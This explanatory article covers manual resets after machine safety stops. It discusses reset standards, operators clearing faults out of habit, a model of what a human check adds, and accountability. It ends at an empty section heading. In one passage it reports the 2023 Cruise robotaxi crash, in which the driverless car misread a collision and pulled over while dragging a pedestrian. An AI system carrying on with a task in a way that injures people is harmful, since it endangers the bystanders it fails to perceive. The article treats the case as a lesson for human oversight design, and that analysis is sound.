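# Requiring a human reset after a machine's safety stop, and the risk that operators clear faults by habit

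## What is a human reset, and what is it for?

A human reset is the action a person takes to let a machine run again after its own protective system has stopped it. Factory robots, driverless trucks and other machines that move without a driver have sensors and control circuits that stop them when something is wrong. After some of these stops, the machine stays locked until someone presses a button. The rule is meant to make a person look at the situation before the machine moves, but the button works whether or not they have looked.

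A driverless truck is carrying a pallet down a warehouse aisle when the laser scanner on its front detects an obstacle. The truck brakes to a stop, a lamp flashes, and a worker walks over.

### From stop to restart

The German sensor maker SICK sells a kit of scanners, switches and a controller for such trucks, known as automated guided vehicles (AGVs). The kit's manual, *Safe AGV Forklift* (2017), describes two zones in the direction of travel. An object in the larger zone, the warning field, makes the truck slow down. An object in the smaller zone, the protective field, triggers the brake and cuts power to the drive. Both zones are larger at high speed because the truck needs more room to stop.

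The halt in the aisle is a safety stop, which a machine's protective system triggers when it detects a danger or a fault. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a dedicated device. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, divides a protective function into detecting the trigger, interpreting the signal, and responding by putting the dangerous part of the machine into a safe state. The safe state is usually one without power, but a walking robot is an exception. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-legged machine that would fall over if a stop cut its power, so its stop leaves it standing, balanced and powered.

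What a machine does once the obstacle has gone depends on its design. SICK's truck drives on by itself two seconds after the protective field is clear. MiR's *Types of stop*, from the manual of a mobile robot, gives the same delay, as does ManualsLib's *HD-1500 Platform Assembly Instructions* for an Omron robot.

Other stops are latched, which means they stay in force after the trigger has gone, until someone resets them. A latched stop is also called a lockout. In a light curtain, which guards an opening with rows of beams, the sensor keeps its outputs off even when every beam is clear again, as Omron's *What is a manual reset?* explains. Engineers also call this function a restart interlock, and according to SICK's *Restart interlock* it can sit in the sensor or in the safety controller. On SICK's truck, excessive speed, a lost sensor connection, an internal fault and a press of the emergency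 stop button all lead to a latched stop.

Obstacle stops can latch too. The German guidance *Laser scanner*, which covers transfer cars running between conveyors, calls for a manual release after a scanner has stopped the car. For driverless trucks, TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that permission to restart automatically depends on the zone in which the truck is running. If the truck in the aisle is in a zone that does not allow automatic restart, it stays stopped even after its path clears.

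The worker may begin by acknowledging the alarm, which tells the system that someone has noticed it but does not change what the machine may do. A buzzer may go quiet, but the truck still cannot move. Some sources use the term more loosely. Ding and colleagues write that the operator must clear the intrusion and "acknowledge" at a screen, and the transfer-car guidance also refers to acknowledgement, but both mean the step that comes next.

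That step is the reset, the human action that cancels a latched stop and permits a restart. The restart is a separate command that sets the machine moving again, and on SICK's truck it has its own button. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes the international standard IEC 60204-1, under which a reset only permits restarting. A worker who presses reset by mistake therefore does not start the machine. MiR uses one flashing button, labelled "Restart", to bring its robot out of every latched stop.

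### Two jobs for one button

People expect a reset to provide both confirmation that nobody is currently in danger and an explanation of why the machine stopped.

The check for people covers what the sensors cannot detect. Apfeld and colleagues give the example of a lathe with safety doors. Opening a door stops the machine, and the drive must not start again while the door is open. If a worker can step behind the door, though, a closed door does not prove that the space is empty, so a deliberate manual reset may be necessary. A SICK scanner manual, reposted as ManualsHive's *Protective field*, similarly allows the protective device to reset itself only if nobody can be in the danger area without triggering it, or if some other arrangement ensures that the area is empty. This helps to explain why some trucks can clear their own obstacle stops. A person standing in the truck's path is still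 in the scanner's field, so the scanner can check whether the path is clear.

If a person is responsible for checking that the danger zone is clear, they need to be able to see into it. The *Manual reset function* clause of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 therefore requires the reset button to be outside the danger zone, where the operator can see whether anyone is inside.

Finding the cause of a stop demands more of the operator, and not all instructions require it. Omron's instructions for light curtains mention only unobstructed beams and safe operation as conditions for a reset. The transfer-car guidance permits a restart only after someone has determined and eliminated the cause of the stop. MiR's requirements depend on the type of stop. After a change of operating mode or a normal start-up, the operator just presses the flashing button. After a detected fault, the operator must look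 up the fault in the robot's interface, consult a page on hardware health and resolve the problem before pressing the same button.

The worker in the aisle can check thoroughly for people. She walks round the truck, looks behind the pallet and along the racks, sees nobody, and presses reset and then restart. The truck moves off and no one gets hurt, but she has not asked why the scanner detected an obstacle in an aisle that was empty when she got there.

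The truck may have stopped because a colleague crossed in front of it and walked on, leaving nothing to find. A loose strip of pallet wrap may be swinging in front of the scanner, in which case the truck will stop again at the next corner. Or a knock may have turned the scanner a few degrees, so that it detected the foot of a rack and now covers only part of the floor ahead. Her inspection of the aisle was correct in all three cases, but in the last she has sent out a truck that may not detect the next person in its way. The danger will arise some minutes later in a different aisle, where she is not looking.

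Checking for people concerns one place at one moment and takes seconds if the view is good. Finding the cause matters for every later run of the machine, and it requires information, some technical knowledge, and often the authority to keep the machine out of service while others wait for it. A control system cannot easily detect whether either has been done. SICK's controller accepts a restart after a valid reset sequence if all the affected safety devices are active. This tests only the equipment and the button presses, so the worker could pass without looking.

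Someone can also fix the fault but neglect to check for people. A technician might read the fault code, replace the faulty part, and press reset without noticing a colleague on the far side of the machine. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that workers who feel rushed to resume operations may overlook where other workers are and skip maintenance and start-up steps.

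### Silencing an alarm and resetting a machine

Much of what researchers know about repeated warnings concerns alarms, which do not necessarily stop anything. The industrial standard ISA-18.2, as reproduced in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that tells the operator of a malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains that this excludes messages meant for the maintenance department and signals that a pump has stopped when stopping is normal.

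An alarm is actionable if someone needs to do something about its cause. Under the ISA-18.2 definition, every alarm should be actionable. But equipment can also emit signals that need no response, and the operator hears the same buzzer for both.

Silencing the buzzer does not change the machine's state. The contents of the alarm standard IEC 62682 (IEC, 2022) list "acknowledged" and "return-to-normal" as separate alarm conditions. For example, an operator can acknowledge an overfill alarm while the tank keeps filling. Silencing can do harm by leaving a real problem without a response, but it does not give the equipment any power it lacked before.

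Resetting a machine after a safety stop allows it to run again. Suppose a safety stop has left a loaded truck in an aisle with its drive power off and its brake on. If a worker only silences the buzzer, the truck stays where it is and blocks the aisle. If she resets and restarts it without finding the fault, it can move again and may hit someone. Clearing a fault in this sense removes a protection that was working, so it is more serious than silencing an alarm, even where the two buttons are side by side and a tired operator presses both in one movement. Findings about ignored alarms can therefore help a good deal in understanding a person's attention at the reset button, but they help less in judging the size of the consequences.

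### Genuine stops, false stops and habit

A stop is genuine if a real danger or fault caused it, and false, or a nuisance stop, if nothing was wrong. The stop caused by the colleague crossing in front of the truck was genuine, even though the danger had passed before the worker arrived.

False stops have many causes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis for a robot that assists in breast imaging, lists misheard speech, an accidental press of the manual stop and a wrong click on the screen. In camera-based light curtains, interference from other sensors can register as an intrusion. *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024) describes a system in which such interference usually lasts two to four camera frames, so the robot stops only when a signal persists for more than four consecutive frames. Where safety takes priority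 over efficiency, the designers suggest stopping on any signal, even if it may be interference.

That choice shows why engineers cannot eliminate false stops by design. Waiting for a fifth frame filters out most of the interference but delays the reaction to a real arm in the beam, while stopping at the first frame gives the fastest protection but causes many interruptions. The mammography analysis rates a stop request that the robot fails to recognise as a high risk, because the robot keeps moving, and an unintended stop as a low one, because it interrupts work and possibly worries a patient. The analysis does not assess how a long run of false stops affects the person who has to clear them. It also proposes an explicit confirmation before the robot resumes, which adds one more button press to every false stop.

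The worker cannot tell false stops from genuine ones by looking at the truck, because both leave it standing in an aisle with its lamp flashing. The problem is even clearer in the cell that Ding and colleagues describe, where either a person or the robot itself can break the surrounding light curtain. An operator who finds nobody at the curtain might blame a glitch when the robot had actually left its working area. The operator can only tell which kind of stop it was by looking for the cause, which is the easiest part of the job to skip.

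The frequency of stops and resets adds to the temptation. For planning purposes, SICK assumes that people or objects will interrupt a truck's protective field about 20 times a day, 15 while it drives forward and 5 in reverse, and that the truck will need 370 resets a year. These are design assumptions, not counts from a warehouse. The 370 equals one routine reset a day plus the four overspeed stops and one emergency stop that SICK also expects each year. If SICK calculated it that way, about 99 in 100 resets don't follow a fault. If obstacle stops also needed a human reset, the same truck would need more than 7,000 resets a year, and a fleet of ten would need about 200 a day.

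Habitual clearing is resetting a stop or silencing an alarm without finding out why it occurred. Railways call it "reset and continue" when a driver does this and then drives on. Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people repeatedly asked to approve a software agent's actions. Fatigue can lead to habitual clearing, but a fresh and attentive operator may also clear a fault without examining it if the stop is holding up the line and nobody has ever objected.

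False stops make it hard to tell whether a compulsory reset adds useful oversight or has become a button that people press by habit, even for someone watching the operators at work. Where nearly all stops are false, an operator who investigates each one and an operator who investigates none will produce almost the same record. In both cases the machine restarts without incident, and the operator who doesn't investigate gets more done. Their records differ noticeably only when a stop is genuine and its cause is still present, and by then the careless operator may have been resetting the machine by habit for years.

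## What do safety rules require before a stopped machine may restart?

Manufacturers that sell machines in the European Union must meet the safety requirements in EU law, and usually do so by following technical standards. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the EU's Official Journal lists a standard for a particular kind of machine, a machine built to that standard is presumed to meet the law.

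ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety controls, has a clause on manual resets. Standards for one kind of machine, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, can add to the general rules or change them. Where the two differ, the specific standard takes precedence, according to the introduction to ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2015).

These rules cover in detail the reset button, its wiring and the people near the machine, but very few require anyone to find out why the machine stopped.

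### The conditions for a manual reset

After a safeguard stops a machine, ISO 13849-1 requires the control system to hold the stop until it is safe to restart. A person must confirm this with a manual reset only if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows a need for one. DGUV's *Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), a leaflet from the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, quotes the conditions that the reset must meet, each of which prevents a particular failure.

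The reset needs its own manually operated device. If closing a guard door also counted as the reset, a worker could accidentally release the machine by shutting the door while a colleague was still inside. With a separate button, closing the door only puts the safeguard back in place. Hauke and colleagues describe the reset as an acknowledgement that people have left the area behind the safeguard.

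An operator must press the reset button deliberately. Designers may recess the button, cover it or use a key switch to keep an elbow or a falling box from resetting the machine. The requirement covers only the physical act of pressing, so an operator who presses the button on purpose but out of habit, without looking up, still meets it.

All safety functions and safeguards must be working before the control system accepts the reset. Otherwise someone could restart a machine whose door switch had failed or whose scanner had lost its connection. This condition comes closest to checking why the machine stopped, because a fault that the control system can detect blocks the reset until someone repairs it. A fault it cannot detect, such as the misaligned scanner on the truck in the aisle, does not block the reset.

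The reset must not move anything, and the machine must wait for a separate start command, as SICK's truck does. Otherwise an operator who pressed reset just to turn off a flashing lamp could injure a colleague reaching in for a jammed part.

In the edition that the leaflet quotes, the last condition on the list is that the control system must accept the reset when the operator releases the button. If the controller only checked whether the button was down, a button that had jammed or been taped down would end the stop each time the light curtain cleared, with nobody there. Waiting for the release prevents this because a button that stays down cannot trigger a reset.

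DGUV compared the two possible designs, one that reacts to the press and one that reacts to the release, by working through what each would do if something in the reset circuit failed:

- **The button jams while pressed.** The press design allows one reset. It can detect the jam at the next stop, provided it first checks that the button is up. The release design allows no reset, but if the button springs back while the machine is waiting for one, the controller will take this for a release and end the stop.
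- **A short circuit puts a constant voltage on the wire.** If this happens while the machine is waiting for a reset, the press design resets by itself. Protecting the cable prevents this. The release design stays stopped, unless the wire then breaks and the voltage drops.
- **The wire breaks.** If there was no voltage on it, neither design can reset, which is inconvenient but safe.
- **Electrical interference causes a short pulse.** The pulse looks like a press followed by a release, so it can trick both designs. Engineers have to filter it out.

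According to the leaflet, both designs can be safe as long as the controller checks for a change in the signal and for faults in the circuit.

The standard has since adopted a similar approach. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that the current edition requires a "monitored signal change" to prevent foreseeable misuse and allows either the press or the release to trigger the reset. Some controllers also measure how long the button stays down. The online help for PLCnext, a control platform from the German company Phoenix Contact, describes a reset function with a minimum and a maximum press duration. A taped-down button would exceed the maximum, and most interference pulses would presumably be too short to reach the minimum.

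DGUV treats the reset as a monitored start function that belongs to a safeguard and does not reduce risk by itself. Designers therefore need not give the reset a separate reliability rating and only have to make sure that adding it does not make the safeguard less safe. Such ratings describe circuits, and there is no corresponding figure for how reliably operators look before they press reset.

The fourth edition now requires designers to specify the conditions that permit a restart after each safety function has acted. They must also minimise any motive for defeating a safety function and consider early on whether people can work with it in practice, as DGUV reports. A light curtain that stops the machine every time a worker reaches for a part gives her a reason to tape down a button. Moving the curtain or the parts removes that reason and leaves her with fewer stops to clear.

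### Which stops may clear without a person?

According to DGUV, a manual reset is needed in practice for interlocked guard doors, and for light curtains and pressure mats that a person can pass and then stand behind. The risk assessment may show that a reset is unnecessary if other equipment detects people throughout the danger area, or if the machine's construction keeps them out. The table shows how this distinction applies to the main kinds of stop.

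| Stop | Trigger | Can it clear without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses a device or pulls a cord | No. Someone must release the device, and this only permits a restart |
| Safety stop at a barrier that people can stand behind | A light curtain, mat or door switch | Normally no |
| Safety stop where sensors cover the whole danger area | A scanner or another detector | Yes, if the risk assessment supports it |
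| Obstacle stop on a driverless truck | The scanner detects something in the truck's path | Yes, in zones where the standard allows it |
| Stop after an internal fault | The control system's own checks | Normally no, because the equipment that would confirm safety may be faulty |

A machine can also make some movements after a safety stop without a reset. Hauke and colleagues work through the example of a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. If a second person reaches through the light curtain, the cut stops immediately, and the knife and clamping bar then return automatically to their starting positions. This moves the blade away from the person's hand, so waiting for an operator to approve it would prolong the danger.

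#### Emergency stops

A person must always clear an emergency stop because the machine has no information about why someone pressed the button. Hauke and colleagues class the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which should still work when the ordinary safeguards have failed or been defeated. In their example of a large machine with 20 emergency stop devices and 50 drives, the designer cannot predict which device someone will press or where the person in danger will be. Whoever comes to release the device faces the same uncertainty, unless the person who pressed it is still there to explain.

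Under both EU law and ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the machine still needs a separate start command after the release.

#### Industrial robots

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 allowed only a person to reset an emergency stop, but it let a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers, be reset manually or automatically. A robot working beside people could therefore pause when someone came close and resume once they had left.

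The third edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), appeared in February 2025. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports changes to the provisions on start interlocks, restart interlocks and resets. The new edition also introduces a "normal stop", partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If workers use the emergency stop for ordinary pauses, most emergency stops will not involve an emergency, and whoever releases the device will get into the habit of assuming there was none.

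#### Driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4 treats the emergency stop and the detection of people as separate safety functions. TÜV Rheinland notes that some of the truck's other functions depend on the brakes and especially on the system for detecting people. Automatic restart is one of these functions, because the scanner that stopped the truck is also used to detect when the way is clear. An error in the scanner therefore affects both the stop and the restart.

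According to the German safety company Pilz, the second edition of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) has more detailed requirements for the active detection field and the "operational stop". In EU law, an operational stop means the motors stay powered while the control system monitors that the machine stays still. It suits a truck that is likely to move again in a few seconds. The new edition also defines the stop function more precisely and sets maximum distances between emergency stop devices.

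### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It then replaces a 2006 directive, but dealers may keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date. The regulation covers factory robots and warehouse trucks but excludes most road vehicles, aircraft and trains.

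A July 2026 amendment to the regulation did not change the date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, the technical requirements for AI systems with a safety function in a machine will move from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The AI Act's requirements include human monitoring, so the new text could eventually affect resets too.

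#### Restarting

The European Union's regulation generally allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control. The same applies to restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". However, a broad exception allows machines in automatic mode to restart without anyone's intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation.

Driverless trucks and robot cells normally run in automatic mode, so the exception for automatic mode covers most of their operation. EU law therefore has no general requirement that autonomous machines wait for a human reset. The manufacturer must decide which stops can safely clear without one and be able to justify that decision in the risk assessment.

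When a person starts the machine, the regulation allows three ways to protect anyone nearby. Either the operator can see from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system prevents a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people by sound or light and give them time to leave or prevent the start.

A machine must also not start unexpectedly when electrical power or a network connection returns. This is important for a fleet of trucks under central control, because people may walk in among the trucks during a brief network failure and be surprised if they all set off when the network recovers.

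#### Supervising autonomous machines

The regulation also has new provisions for autonomous mobile machinery, which can perform its safety functions in its working area without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote human supervisor. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

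The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are allowed only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. If a supervisor orders a truck to start while someone is standing in front of it, the truck should therefore not hit that person.

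The provisions on supervision require that the supervisor have a complete and accurate view of the machine's current operation, movement and safe positioning, and receive alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations. They do not require anyone to explain the last stop before starting the machine remotely.

The European Union also requires machines whose behaviour can change through learning, or that work with varying levels of autonomy, to record how their safety software reached its decisions. The data must be kept for one year, and its legal purpose is to let the manufacturer prove to the authorities that the machine complies with the regulation. Such a record could show why a truck stopped in an empty aisle, but the provision does not require that the operator see it before pressing reset.

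#### Allowing for human habits

A manufacturer's risk assessment must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the regulation defines as use that departs from the instructions but may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Pressing reset without looking seems to fit, especially on a machine that stops many times a day. The regulation also requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations.

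This requirement is hard to apply strictly to manual resets, because the operator's check is meant to cover what the sensors miss. If a careless press of the reset button is foreseeable, the machine should remain safe after it, but a machine that could guarantee this might not need a manual reset. In practice, the requirement is probably most useful as a reason to leave less for the operator to check, for example by adding a sensor behind the light curtain. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to reduce false stops before relying on an operator to treat every stop as genuine.

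### Rules that require someone to find the cause

Most duties to investigate a stop come from instructions for particular machines, such as the German guidance for transfer cars and the MiR manual. A few general rules also require more than a check of present conditions.

One rule concerns emergency stop cords, which run along conveyors and other long machines so that workers can pull them at any point. Under ISO 13850, the person who resets the cord should be able to see its whole length. If that is not practicable, the instructions must tell them to inspect the machinery along the whole cord before resetting it, to find out why someone pulled it. The reason might be a worker with a sleeve caught in a roller 40 metres away, so the same inspection serves to check for people in danger and to find the cause of the stop.

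The US workplace rule on circuit breakers, 29 CFR 1910.334(b)(2), forbids switching a tripped circuit back on by hand until someone has determined that the circuit and its equipment are safe to energise. A tripped breaker works much like a latched stop, since it cuts off the power and stays off until someone moves the handle back. The rule also forbids repeatedly reclosing a breaker or repeatedly restoring power through new fuses.

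Under a note to the rule, nobody has to examine the equipment before restoring power if the design of the circuit and its protective devices shows that an overload caused the trip. A short circuit or other fault does require an examination. The electrician may not need to find the exact damaged wire to comply, but has to know what kind of cause it was. The ban on repeated resets also covers people who are sure the trip was false, who might be right once, but repeated trips are evidence that they are wrong.

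Controls for oil burners have a similar limit built in. If the burner fails to produce a flame, the control shuts it down and keeps it off until someone resets it. Each reset starts another attempt to light the burner, which can spray more unburned oil into the chamber. A late ignition can then set all the accumulated oil alight at once. Honeywell's R7184 control therefore allows only three resets before it enters a restricted mode. The count returns to zero after the burner completes a normal heating cycle.

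The limit allows for the occasional false stop. A householder can clear one without calling anyone, and a burner that then runs normally regains its full allowance of resets. Repeated failures are more likely to indicate a real fault, so the control makes the next reset harder. Neither the control nor the householder has to identify the cause.

The rules for breakers and burners may be stricter because the restart itself can add to the damage. Reclosing a breaker onto a short circuit sends a large current through the fault again, and another failed ignition leaves more oil in the burner's chamber. By contrast, a driverless truck with a misaligned scanner can restart many times without harming anyone, until a person steps into the part of the floor that the scanner no longer covers. Nuclear plants, where an unexplained shutdown could point to a serious fault, hold formal reviews before a restart.

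A rule is also easier to enforce when it depends on a number. The breaker rule relies on someone honestly determining that the circuit is safe, which the breaker cannot verify. A burner control can count its own resets, but a technician can end its restricted mode by holding down the same reset button for 30 seconds. A householder who has watched the technician can do it too, even if no one has found the blocked nozzle.

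## What can a person at the reset button add?

A person at the reset button prevents an accident only if the stop is genuine, the machine's own checks have missed the problem, the person really looks, and looking reveals what is wrong. Multiplying the chances of these by the number of stops gives a simple model:

Dangerous restarts prevented = N × p × (1 − a) × q × d

- N is the number of stops that need a reset.
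- p is the share of those stops that are genuine.
- a is the share of genuine stops in which automatic checks already catch the problem and keep the machine locked.
- q is the share of stops at which the person really looks.
- d is the chance that looking reveals the problem.

For this purpose, p should include only genuine stops whose cause is still present at the reset.

In an invented example, a warehouse has 1,000 stops a month that need a reset, and 20 of them are genuine. Automatic checks catch 10 of those, and a worker who looks before resetting spots the problem in 90% of the rest. A worker who always looks therefore prevents 9 dangerous restarts a month, while one who looks one time in ten prevents an average of 0.9.

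At five minutes each, resets take about 83 hours a month whether workers pay full attention or clear faults by habit, as long as the careless worker still walks to the machine. Preventing one dangerous restart therefore takes about 9 hours of resets with full attention and more than 90 hours with habitual clearing. These figures don't include any risk to the person who walks up to the machine.

The number of stops also limits the share a person can examine. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, argues that people review in name only once the volume persistently exceeds their capacity. If the warehouse can spare only 40 hours a month, workers can properly check at most 480 stops, or 48% of the total, and prevent about 4 dangerous restarts. If engineers removed 520 false stops, the same workers, taking no more care than before, could check all the remaining 480 and prevent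 9.

### Seeing what the automatic checks missed

d is easy to overestimate, because the person only makes a difference at stops where the automatic checks failed. In the example's ten remaining cases, the control system's data looked normal. An operator who consults only the status screen sees the same data, so she will miss what the checks missed, however carefully she reads it.

On the truck with the misaligned scanner, the screen shows a working scanner and a clear protective field, but someone standing beside the truck might notice the scratched housing or the odd angle. If the screen reveals only 10% of the missed problems (another invented figure), reading it at every stop prevents one dangerous restart a month, which is hardly better than looking properly one time in ten.

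Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a similar multiplication to show the value of a recovery attempt. If a task fails 5% of the time and recovery also fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate falls to 0.25%. This holds only if the two failures are independent. If whatever makes the task fail always makes the recovery fail too, the rate stays at 5%.

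Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's example of robots in nuclear gloveboxes, sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material, shows how a shared cause can arise. Small viewing hatches and clouded surfaces block the view of both operators and cameras. Adding cameras is not enough to solve this, so they suggest finding a different angle through an area that is not clouded.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators paid close attention to misleading instruments. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a control room with no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full while the plant was losing water. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the uranium core melted. The formula has no term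 for this kind of harm, because it covers only checks that reveal a problem or have no effect.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate how much of an outcome depends on the person. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

Human share = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system finally takes, and H(Z) is the uncertainty about it. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the automation measured and decided. The share is 0 when the automation's output fully determines the action and 1 when the action is independent of that output.

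Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system that classifies targets but leaves the final decision to a person. If the automation's sensitivity in telling targets from other objects is more than twice the person's, the human share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times the person's, the share is close to zero. These results assume a rational person who knows how good the automation is and can observe something it does not measure. Without that separate observation, the automation's output would determine every decision such a person made, and the share would be zero.

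The measure captures how much an operator influences the machine, not how useful that influence is. An operator who decided each reset by tossing a coin would have a share of 1. A careful operator who refuses nine restarts in a thousand has little influence on the machine's overall behaviour, but those nine refusals may be valuable.

European data protection law has a comparable test. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits basing decisions that significantly affect people solely on automated processing. The 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment concerned lenders that rely heavily on an agency's credit score. As Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) read it in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision made this way as solely automated because the person at the lender considered no other relevant data. The regulation concerns personal data and would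 not normally cover a truck's reset, but an operator who relies only on the truck's status screen is in much the same position as the person at the lender.

Separate information also has to come from the right place. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the detection system displayed a warning without the exact location, as Chiodo and colleagues recount. An employee on his third day at work phoned a guard, who went to check but climbed to the attic of the building next door. The fire brigade received a call more than 30 minutes after the first detection. The guard did look, so q was 100%, but d was zero until he reached the right attic.

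### Judgement, local knowledge and delay

A robotaxi crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is strong evidence for making a machine wait for a person. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from the reports of an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

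The taxi's software classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, while the taxi was still moving, and could see and hear what had happened. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed their approval before moving again.

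The automatic check failed, but d was probably high. One of the taxi's own cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, so the remote staff did not need other sensors. The software had failed to classify or track her feet and legs. A person watching the raw video could have interpreted it independently, whereas a display reading "side impact" would only have repeated the software's mistake.

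Collision stops are also much rarer than ordinary obstacle stops, and a much larger share of them involve real danger. Suppose a fleet has 10 collision stops a month, 90% of them genuine, and the other figures stay as in the warehouse example. A person who always looks before resetting would prevent about 4 dangerous restarts in 50 minutes of work, compared with 9 in 83 hours in the warehouse.

It is unclear whether the remote staff would have kept the taxi still. Koopman finds no sign that they called emergency services, although they appear to have known that someone was hurt. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, based on information from the remote staff.

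At an ordinary reset button, a person can only release the machine or leave it stopped, so even good judgement adds little. Chiodo and colleagues call this kind of role "trivial monitoring". They contrast it with "endpoint action", in which the person completes the decision, and "involved interaction", in which the person and the system repeatedly exchange information. With a route planner, for example, a driver might accept or reject a single route, choose between several, or answer questions that shape the whole journey.

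Chiodo and colleagues borrow this classification from the theory of computation, where an algorithm can consult an outside source called an oracle. They count a human answer as a real contribution only if it can lead to different results, and they do not count stopping without a result. But when a machine could injure someone, the person is there to stop it. In the example, the person prevents nine dangerous restarts, each time by refusing to continue. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a human gatekeeper may have a crucial safety role.

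They also warn that people in such roles may lack the courage or perceived authority to halt a process. A worker who notices the crooked scanner prevents nothing if she does not dare to keep the truck out of service, so d has to include the chance that she acts on what she finds.

Local knowledge can help a worker catch more dangerous stops without looking at more stops overall. The formula assumes that people are equally likely to look at genuine and false stops, but an experienced worker may know that a contractor is behind the racks today, or that the same truck has already stopped twice at this corner. If she looks at one stop in ten but those include half of the dangerous ones, she prevents 4.5 dangerous restarts a month instead of 0.9. Her experience could also mislead her if she has learned to dismiss the stops at that corner.

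A compulsory reset also delays the restart, which can help even if nobody looks. During a five-minute walk, someone in the truck's path has time to move away. A timer could provide this delay much more cheaply, but it would not have freed the woman under the taxi. In her case, a delay would have helped by giving the remote staff time to look. Waiting also causes problems for other people. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis that had blocked traffic by stopping may have encouraged Cruise to have its vehicles clear the road quickly.

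### Who answers for the restart?

Requiring a named person to press the button gives investigators someone to question and that person a reason to take care. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, argues that people who approve a machine's actions have a safety responsibility, even if the company calls them assistants. A system with enough confidence to act would not need to request approval. If the person's answer cannot change what the machine does, Koopman considers the request a waste of time.

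In the model, accountability can raise q, because the operator decides whether to look. If accountability led the worker who looks one time in ten to look three times in ten, she would prevent 2.7 dangerous restarts instead of 0.9. It does little for the other factors, because the designer largely determines how much the automatic checks catch and what an operator can see, and the employer decides how many machines she looks after and how much time she has.

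In the example, even the worker who always looks fails to catch one dangerous restart a month, because looking reveals only nine of the ten problems. The record lists her as the person who released the machine, even though she followed every instruction.

Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest operator may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error within two weeks, although the operators had worked with misleading displays and the managers had tolerated recurring faults in the clogged pipe.

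Aircraft certification can have a similar effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, and only the human is left to blame. Similarly, a safety controller that accepts a valid reset has worked as specified, even if the truck's scanner was crooked.

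Elish does not think this outcome is inevitable. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the press reported it. Her argument is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not cover specific theories of legal liability.

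*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a stricter condition for naming someone as responsible, called "tracing", which requires connecting the system's behaviour to a suitable person. A manager who neither understands the system nor can change it does not meet this condition. On that view, a worker who can only press reset is a poor choice to answer for a design fault, but she can reasonably answer for whether she walked round the truck before pressing it.

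Chiodo and colleagues note that the more a person and a system influence each other, the more the person can contribute, but the harder it is to establish who caused a failure. With a reset button, investigators can easily tell who pressed it and when, partly because that person had so little other influence. Chiodo and colleagues suggest British asbestos cases as one possible model for sharing responsibility. In those cases, courts divided liability among employers according to how long each had exposed the worker.

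### When designers rely on the person

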